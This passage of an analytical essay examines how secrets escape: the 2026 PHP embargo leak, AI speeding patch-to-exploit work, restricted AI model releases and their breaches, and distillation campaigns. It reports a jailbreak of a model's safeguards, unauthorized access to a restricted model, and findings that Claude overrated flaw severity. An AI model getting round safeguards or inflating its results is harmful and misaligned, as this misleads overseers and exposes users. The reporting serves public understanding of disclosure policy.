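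Its successor, linux-distros, encrypts each message separately for each recipient. Alexander Peslyak, who runs it, admits only distributors that have promptly fixed public flaws for at least a year and can get an existing member to vouch for them. Members may use a warning only to repair their own systems, and may share it only with people in their organisation who need to know. No embargo can last more than 14 days, and the rules recommend fewer than seven.

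Because of this limit, finders usually wait to tell the list until a patch is almost ready. The security company Qualys published timelines for four serious flaws that it handled this way:

| Software with the flaw | Qualys told developers | Qualys told the list | Publication | Days on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo | 13 January 2021 | 19 January 2021 | 26 January 2021 | 7 |
| Polkit | 18 November 2021 | 11 January 2022 | 25 January 2022 | 14 |
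| GNU C Library | 4 September 2023 | 19 September 2023 | 3 October 2023 | 14 |
| OpenSSH | 19 May 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 1 July 2024 | 11 |

All four embargoes held until the agreed date. These well-known cases from one experienced company are not enough to estimate a failure rate, but they show how the list reduces the risk of a leak. A handful of developers knew about the Polkit flaw for 54 days, but dozens of distributors knew for only 14, which limits the product of people and time in the leak formula.

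### A broker with a reason to leak

Everything so far assumes that recipients of a warning want it to stay private. Kannan and Telang (2005) questioned this in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again*. Companies such as iDefense had begun to pay people who found flaws and warn their own subscribers before the public knew. The paper compares such a broker with a body like CERT, which pays finders nothing and warns all users.

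A broker who sells early warning of software flaws can earn more if a flaw leaks to attackers, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attack would cost a company $1 million, and a company without early warning has a 1% chance of suffering one before the public patch. A subscription that removes this risk is worth $10,000. If the flaw leaks, the chance rises to 5% and the subscription is worth $50,000. A broker with 100 subscribers could then earn up to $5 million instead of $1 million, and the subscribers would still be safe. If 10,000 other companies have no subscription, the leak raises their expected losses by $400 million in total.

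Kannan and Telang conclude that an unregulated market of this kind almost always leaves society worse off than CERT does, because the broker has an incentive to leak. If the broker does not leak, the market improves matters, since payment encourages people to look for flaws and report them. They prefer a publicly funded body that pays finders and warns everyone.

A real broker that leaked flaws would also risk getting caught, losing customers and ending up in court. The evidence suggests that real brokers behaved better than the model predicts. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, studied two years of alerts from companies' security systems and found that flaws disclosed through such markets attracted fewer attacks, which also spread more slowly. If brokers had leaked regularly, one would expect more attacks and faster spread. The model is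 still a useful warning about choosing recipients, because a company that sells protection gains when people without its product get hurt.

### The PHP embargo of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of a dangerous flaw in it in 2024. Nobody knew of a working attack, every possible repair had drawbacks, and the security team could not agree on which to use, so the work stalled for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure". Supporters of full disclosure had complained about this kind of delay in the 1990s, but publishing the flaw in 2024 would have shown attackers where to look before a repair was ready.

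On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. The PHP Foundation received reports of the same underlying problem from OpenAI that day and from the security firm Wiz on 24 August. The Foundation made fixing it its top priority and planned to release patches for this flaw and a related one on 22 October.

In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who worked on the fixes, explained why many people had to know beforehand. The PHP project publishes only source code, and most users get PHP from a Linux distributor or in a ready-made package, so each supplier had to prepare its own version of the patch. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies, while firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect sites whose owners were slow to update. *Chainguard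 Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reported that Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, put the total at close to 100 vendors.

News of the flaws leaked at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, 70 days after Calif's report and two days before the planned release. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, traced the leak to a post on the forum Hacker News that gave the flaws' official identifiers and the affected versions but no technical details. The poster had not known of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

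The PHP team had reserved the right to release early if details became public. But distributors were still packaging the fix, and *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) explains that releasing it that afternoon would have left many users with no easy way to update. The team instead brought the release forward by one day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. A holder who notices a leak can therefore need most of a day to respond, even with a finished patch.

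Two more breaches followed. At around 20:00 UTC Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies circulated after the company deleted it. At 07:41 UTC the next morning Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, published fixed versions more than six hours early, allowing attackers to study the fix before most users had it.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said he had acted because other vendors in the group had confirmed attacks. Adermann replied that people had only been probing and nobody had reported a successful attack. Barnes agreed with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it. Amazon's records make Lorenc's worry look more reasonable. Poireault (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that Amazon had logged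 an attempt to exploit the flaws on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, three days before the forum post, and several more from about 02:00 UTC on 21 October. It was unclear whether these attempts would have worked on real systems, but someone had obtained or discovered the secret while the embargo still appeared to be intact.

Exploitation attempts multiplied once the patches were out. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, counted thousands in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Governments had taken many sites, including more than 30 British government services, offline as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Many systems had no patch to install. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*,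 cited a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions of PHP too old for official fixes, and the security group Cisco Talos's estimate that about half of vulnerable systems might never be patched.

The known damage was much smaller than people had feared. As of 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no publicly known victim. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to break into. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws in a campaign that compromised 24 firewalls and led to a breach of a network connected to the US government.

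Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the embargo had "largely held" and had probably prevented many break-ins, though he also thought defenders had been lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of victims cannot settle that question, because early patches, firewall rules and taking sites offline would have reduced the damage even from a real emergency. Whittaker's view seems more likely for the large hosts, which had the fix before attackers could study it. Owners of old, unsupported systems gained little from the ten weeks of secrecy.

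### How AI has shortened the workable embargo

Attackers were turning patches into exploits long before modern AI. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* that a program could do this for five Microsoft products, in some cases within minutes. They warned that this made it dangerous to release a patch to some users before others. In January 2022 a public exploit for a flaw in Polkit appeared within about three hours of the flaw's announcement.

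AI models have made this work easier and put it within reach of more people. Dusch told Barnes that anyone could now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before, even when the patch was released without source code. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* reported that attack tools were public within hours after researchers disclosed a serious flaw in the website software WordPress on 17 July 2026. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reported that this speed was why the participants in the PHP embargo wanted patches to be ready at the moment of disclosure.

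Some flaws still take longer to exploit than others. Five days after the PHP release, when much of the industry was using AI to work on the problem, a threat analyst at the security firm watchTowr told SC Media UK that nobody was yet exploiting the flaws reliably and indiscriminately. The security firm Trail of Bits had a far more dependable exploit but kept it private.

AI has probably changed embargoes more by making it easy to find a flaw from a hint. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. By Lorenc's account, the company found the flaw that night, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. Lorenc had a motive to stress how easy this was, since it was one of his reasons for breaking the embargo. But Clint Gibler, who heads OpenAI's cyber research team, described something similar on a larger scale. TechTarget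 quoted him as saying that once the rumour started on 20 October, "immediately people everywhere began their own vuln hunting".

The PHP secret lasted about ten weeks while few outsiders had any reason to look for it. Once they did, the team could safely wait only about another day. Some established practices, such as announcing a patch in advance, now look risky. In October 2022 the makers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, gave administrators a week's notice of a critical patch so they could prepare. With a similar notice today, attackers would know which program to search and have a week to search it with AI.

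The number of embargoes is growing too. Lorenc said that Chainguard had been handling hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. The PHP security team published 15 flaws between 1 July and mid-October and dealt with more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A team that busy has less time to write each patch, although it now needs to finish sooner.

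Organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to Moody's, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. An embargo among a hundred vendors is now unlikely to last that long. Early warning is therefore more valuable to a hosting or firewall company that can protect thousands of sites in a day than to a supplier whose customers must each install the patch themselves.

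## AI models released to selected users

An embargo on a software flaw ends when the patch is released, because the patch reveals the flaw. An AI developer has no such deadline and can restrict a model for as long as it likes.

### Weights, access and answers

Developers can give selected users a model's weights or only access to a hosted model. The weights are files that fit on a disk one person can carry, even for a large model, so they are easy to copy, and a stolen copy can't be recalled. An intruder who gains access to a hosted model can get answers from it but not the weights, and loses access once someone notices and cuts it off.

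A model's answers can reveal part of the model. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models, for under $20, by sending carefully chosen requests to the public interface. One layer is far from a working model, but a rival can get a working model with some of the same skills through distillation, which means collecting a large number of the original model's answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. Distillation doesn't recover any of the original's weights, but the rival owns the weights of the new model.

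### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

The first well-known attempt to restrict a language model began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the full model on 5 November. Before the full release, four research groups studied the model under a legal agreement.

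No leak from those groups came to light, but other people rebuilt the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His model later turned out to be weaker than the original. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their version in August, six months after the restriction began. They had no inside help and modest resources, training the model with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

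OpenAI reported what it had learned in August and November:

- Readers found the text convincing. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate its credibility out of ten, and the full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version.
- The Middlebury Institute's centre on extremism showed that people could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for particular ideologies.
- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which it thought too low for a detector to work alone.
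- It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

The credibility scores are the best argument for releasing in stages, because they suggested that the last step would add little danger, which OpenAI could not have known in February. The lack of misuse is weaker evidence. GPT-2 wrote fluent text that often wandered off the subject, so a full release in February might have done just as little harm.

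### Weights sent to approved users

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them.

Meta said some people had tried to get round its approval process, but it defended its approach and kept approving researchers. It also asked websites to take down copies, but this could not remove the files already on people's computers. A week after the leak, a programmer published software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. In July Meta let almost anyone download the next version.

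A week is a very short time for a leak under the leak formula. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people, a number chosen only for illustration. For an even chance of a leak within seven days, each person would need about a 3.6% chance of leaking the model per year, which is 360 times the 1 in 10,000 assumed earlier. That rate is believable for LLaMA because many AI researchers think models should be open, the files were easy to copy, and many people wanted them (Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access).

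The next leak came from a paying customer. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, confirmed within days that it was an old Mistral model and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had finished the main training at the end of September 2023, so the weights had stayed private for four months at most.

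Mensch said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from. A watermark may discourage leaks by making the culprit easier to find, but it cannot undo a leak. Mistral hardly tried to recover the file, and Mensch responded on the upload page by suggesting that the user credit the company. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was already out of date and not especially dangerous.

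### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much more to fear from a leak of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April 2026 because of its skill at breaking into software. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune* revealed the model's existence in March, after a security lapse left details of it in a publicly accessible database. Anthropic had not yet announced the model, but it could no longer hide that such a model was possible.

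On 7 April Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme to let selected organisations use it for defence. Its staff had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the announcement, Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and described the project as an urgent attempt to use them for defence first. Anthropic thus accepted the leak argument's premise that secrecy would not last, but valued restricted release for the time it would give defenders.

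The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 more organisations received access, for a total of roughly 50. Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Nobody has published a count of individual users, though one outside estimate put the number in the thousands.

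The restriction failed the same day, when a private chat group whose members look for unreleased AI models as a hobby gained access to Mythos. *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 21 April 2026) reported the access, which the group demonstrated with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group used the access of a member who worked for a contractor, along with information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI, so a leak at one firm made a leak at another easier.

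Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its own core systems. No report suggested that anyone had copied the weights. Outsiders could not check this, and Anthropic had reason to hope the investigation would find only limited access, because it was then suing the US Department of Defense in a dispute over how safely its AI could be controlled. Jungco (2026) noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the full extent of the access was still unclear. Anthropic did not mention the incident in its progress reports of 22 May and 2 June, though it said in June that new partners would have to meet its security requirements before getting access.

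The group apparently did no damage. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, its members used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic was lucky, because a criminal group that got in the same way would have had two weeks with the model before the press reported the breach.

The breach is evidence against the security of Anthropic's suppliers more than against restricted release, and it doesn't prove that 50 organisations are too many. If 5,000 people each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of a leak on the first day would be about 1 in 730, so the number of people with access probably doesn't explain the breach. The intruders came in through a contractor that already worked for Anthropic, not through one of the companies it had chosen to help. Bloomberg's source said they could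 also use other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the weakness probably existed before Project Glasswing, and the group might have reached Mythos even if Anthropic had shared it with none of those companies, unless it had excluded its contractors too.

### What defenders fixed

By 21 April, the day of Bloomberg's report, Mozilla had already used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. This was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could use.

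Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about six weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, included more than five times as many patches as usual in its latest release. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, and it withheld most of the details to avoid helping attackers.

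Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. The company said the number was low because most maintainers were still early in the 90 days it allowed them, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

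Anthropic's running count, which covers flaws of every severity, shows how the backlog grew. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches (quoted in Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Over those 164 days, it sent maintainers about 21 new reports a day, and they patched about three. The number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some reports will turn out to be mistaken, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. The count also includes flaws found with other Claude models.

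Critics doubted even these figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026), of the security firm VulnCheck, found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's headline count was 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Garrity also found that Claude had overstated how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

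In 18 cases, maintainers had already patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. The company had been holding back thousands of possible flaws while people checked them, and other researchers were looking at the same code.

The benefit of the restricted release therefore went mostly to organisations that could both use the model and repair their own software. Mozilla could do both within weeks. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source library got a list of problems, sometimes a long one, but no extra time to fix them. A patch to a widely used program also protects many people who have never heard of Mythos, so it would be unfair to call the project a failure. But fixing open-source software clearly took longer than the few months for which Anthropic could hope to stay ahead.

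### How long the head start lasted

By one measure, the head start lasted 23 days. On 30 April Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed to an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale to the public, comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, though the network had no active defences. The Institute thought such skills increasingly arose as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, which would mean that a developer can produce a dangerous model without intending to.

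A newer version of Mythos Preview later scored higher than GPT-5.5 when the Institute, or AISI, tested it on two simulated networks. Mythos completed the attack on the first network in six of ten attempts and on the second, which was harder, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference on the first network could easily be chance, but no model before that version of Mythos had completed the second.

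Schneier went further and denied that Mythos was any better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience is evidence against this, at least for the comparison with Anthropic's earlier model. If he were right, the restriction would have delayed attackers very little, and the breach would have mattered less.

Anthropic expected a longer lead. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. GPT-5.5, one model from one rival, does not contradict that forecast about many companies, but an attacker needs only one such model. How much GPT-5.5 helped attackers also depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and Anthropic had written in May that no company's safeguards were strong enough for such models.

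A three-week lead would have been just long enough for one round of repairs, at Anthropic's average of two weeks to fix a serious open-source flaw. Most organisations would not have had time to install them, which typically takes about three months. The firms that gained most from so short a lead were those that could automatically update their own services or their customers' software.

### From selected partners to the public

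Anthropic widened access in steps. On 2 June it announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This expansion brought the total to around 200 organisations. If the average number of users per organisation stayed the same, the yearly risk of a leak would be four times as high.

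Even that was far short of what Anthropic thought defenders needed. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Fouchier made a similar point about flu laboratories, on a much smaller scale. Nobody could keep a secret among so many people, so Anthropic would eventually have to limit what people could do with the model instead of choosing who could use it.

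*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement of Mythos. Anthropic had built in safeguards to stop people using Fable for cyberattacks. The timing was surprising because a week earlier, on 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release.

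Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a newer restricted model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. Thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, but the company expected that someone would eventually find one.

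Whatever the merits of the order, it shows that a developer that has kept a model's weights can still withdraw the model after release. Anthropic switched off a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Meta could no longer do that with LLaMA a week after its release. But Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so security teams that relied on Mythos 5 lost access along with everyone else.

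Anthropic later restored Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the arrangement the company has settled on, in which the public gets a version that passes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Security teams can apply for fuller access, including to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic now withholds a few of the model's abilities from the public rather than the whole model. This lets far more people benefit, but anyone can now try to get past the safeguards, whereas in April an outsider first had to find a way to reach the model.

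### Distillation as a leak

Distillation threatens a hosted model even when nobody breaks in, because a rival can pay for the model's answers and train its own model on them. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models, but gave few details. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

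In June Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter to two US senators about an alleged campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging some 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What its operators sought |
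|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, understanding of images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and reasoning over many steps |

The description of Alibaba's aims comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. None of the four campaigns appears to have targeted knowledge of weapons or ready-made attacks. But a model better at programming and working through long tasks is probably also better at finding and exploiting flaws, if the UK Institute is right about where those skills come from.

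Anthropic sells no access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with ordinary customers' requests to make them harder to spot. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

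The distillation claims are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors. The company says it traced the accounts through technical records, in some cases to named researchers, and that other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and cited the campaigns as an argument for them, so it had a reason to make distillation sound important. It counted exchanges but did not measure how much the rival models improved, so nobody can say how much of Claude's ability leaked.

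Experiments suggest that distillation can produce large gains, within limits. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training a smaller model on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked answers from its own model R1. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers. MiniMax allegedly collected 16 times as many exchanges as the number of examples DeepSeek used, though many may have been of little use for training.

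In an older and less successful attempt at copying, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers in 2023. The copies picked up its confident style but improved little on tasks that the answers did not cover. Together, the experiments suggest that distillation mainly transfers the skills covered by the collected answers, and that the copier needs a capable model to start with. Distillation is therefore likely to help well-funded AI companies rather than lone criminals, unless one of those companies then publishes the weights of its copy.

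A restricted release protects well against distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to copy it. Alibaba's alleged campaign happened while Mythos Preview was open only to Anthropic's partners and before Fable 5 existed, so its operators were presumably questioning weaker models that anyone could buy. Anthropic did not say that they had obtained any answers from Mythos, though it told the senators that distillation would help China reach the same level sooner. Hiding 25,000 fake accounts among 50 known organisations would be hard. The intruders who used Mythos to build websites would have needed to collect far more answers to copy it, and that much traffic would have made them easier to notice.

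General release removes that protection, except where Anthropic's current safeguards preserve it. If Fable 5.2 passes hacking questions to a weaker model, a distiller who asks thousands of them learns mostly what the weaker model can do. Programming and other ordinary skills have no such barrier. Anthropic can close the accounts it catches, but the distiller keeps the answers already collected and any model trained on them.

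## Secrets lost without a leak: inference and independent discovery

Copying a model by distillation requires querying it, but outsiders can also get a secret without any access to its holder. They may infer it from published fragments, from how defenders behave or from a sudden silence on the topic, or they may discover it in their own research. A secret can therefore get out even if every recipient keeps it. Where this happens often, the leak argument is right that secrets don't last but wrong about the reason, and sharing them with fewer people does little to protect them.

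### Flerov and the missing fission papers

In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without any outside cause. They reported this in an American journal, and Flerov waited for foreign colleagues to respond. By early 1942 he was an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, where he looked through the recent American journals in the university library. He found nothing about his discovery or anything else about nuclear fission. The best-known fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject.

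In 1940 American physicists organized themselves to withhold papers on fission, mainly to keep them from Germany, and a committee under Gregory Breit persuaded authors and journal editors to cooperate. The *Physical Review* received the first papers on plutonium in early 1941 but did not print them until 1946.

Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942 that the silence was the best proof of serious work abroad, and that the Soviet Union had to start its own. The government restarted uranium research that September. How much the letter contributed is unclear, because Soviet spies had already sent home a British report that a bomb was feasible.

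A silence is stronger evidence of secrecy when a reader would otherwise expect more papers. If physicists normally publish λ papers a month on a subject, the chance of seeing none for *t* months by luck is e^(−λ*t*). Suppose Flerov expected one paper a month and found none for six months. Luck would produce such a gap about once in 400 times, while a secret project would nearly always produce it. If he had initially thought a secret project was 5% likely, the gap should have raised his estimate to about 95%.

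The inference is much weaker if the silence could have an innocent explanation. American physicists had other war work, such as radar, which could also have stopped them publishing. If Flerov had thought there was a 10% chance of such an explanation, the same gap would have raised his estimate only to about one in three. More months of silence would have added little evidence, since physicists busy with other war work would have stayed silent in those months too.

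The holder of a secret can therefore give away less by continuing to publish harmless work than by stopping all publication at once. In 1944, security agents questioned John Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, about a story he had printed about a uranium bomb. He and the writer, Cleve Cartmill, had relied on papers from before the war. By Campbell's account, he told the agents that readers would notice if stories about atomic energy suddenly disappeared, and they let him carry on.

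Flerov learned that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, but nothing about how to build one.

### Morland and the hydrogen bomb

Public sources can reveal more than a project's existence. From 1964 to 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore ran an experiment in which three young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets tried to design a fission bomb from published material. Weapons experts judged that their design would probably have worked. The physicists had doctorates, though, and took almost three years.

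Howard Morland had much less training. He was a freelance journalist and former air force pilot who had taken only a few science courses. In 1978 he set out to discover the principle of the hydrogen bomb, which the US government still kept classified, and to show that official secrecy mainly kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. He read encyclopaedia articles and government publications, toured weapons factories with official permission and asked scientists to comment on his guesses. After about six months he had an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin.

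The Department of Energy obtained a draft and asked the magazine to let it rewrite the technical parts. When the editors refused, the government sued. Its lawyers argued that, under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anybody thought of it, even a journalist who had never seen classified material. In March 1979, federal judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He accepted that the article was not a guide to building a hydrogen bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner.

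The lawsuit itself helped expose the secret. By asking a court to stop the article, the government revealed that Morland was at least close to the truth, which readers could not otherwise have known. Other people began to search. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on the subject on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where officials had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, put together his own account and sent it to a senator and several newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

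The court order delayed Morland's article by about six months and made it famous. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested one by 1968, and any other government would still have needed the materials, factories and engineers. The case is better evidence about inference than about the harm of publishing. But Morland did not work from documents alone. Scientists' reactions to his guesses helped him discard wrong ones, and he still made a mistake, which the magazine corrected a month later.

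### Cryptography discovered in secret and again in public

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key in advance. Public-key cryptography removes this need. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps another, which decrypts it.

James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, though he did not know how to build it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another way for strangers to agree on a key in 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret and made little use of it. Academics in the United States then discovered the same ideas independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published theirs in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found their system, RSA, the next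 year. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997.

Another discovery, differential cryptanalysis, stayed secret for much longer. It attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the results differ. Designers at IBM knew of it by 1974, while they were working on the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and they strengthened the cipher against it. The NSA also knew of the technique and asked IBM not to explain the design, because the explanation would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that his team had already known about it.

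| Discovery | Found in secret | Found in public | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography is possible | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 |
| The RSA system | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | At least 16 |

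No leak is known to have contributed to any of these public discoveries. The differences probably depend largely on how many outsiders were working on each problem. In the mid-1970s, several academics were already studying how strangers could share keys, but very few people outside governments and IBM were trying to break modern ciphers. The table omits any secret discovery that outsiders have yet to make, so it may make such secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

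The silence about the Data Encryption Standard also misled people. Critics noticed that the NSA would not explain parts of the design and suspected that it had hidden a weakness there. They were right that the agency was hiding something, but it was hiding the reason those parts were strong. (The agency had also pressed for a short key, which was a real weakness that everyone could see.)

### How often others find the same software flaw

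The rate of independent discovery is easier to estimate for software flaws, because so many people look for them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied 207 flaws that a private group of exploit developers had found between 2002 and 2016 and mostly kept to itself. They estimated that a flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, and that other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a typical year.

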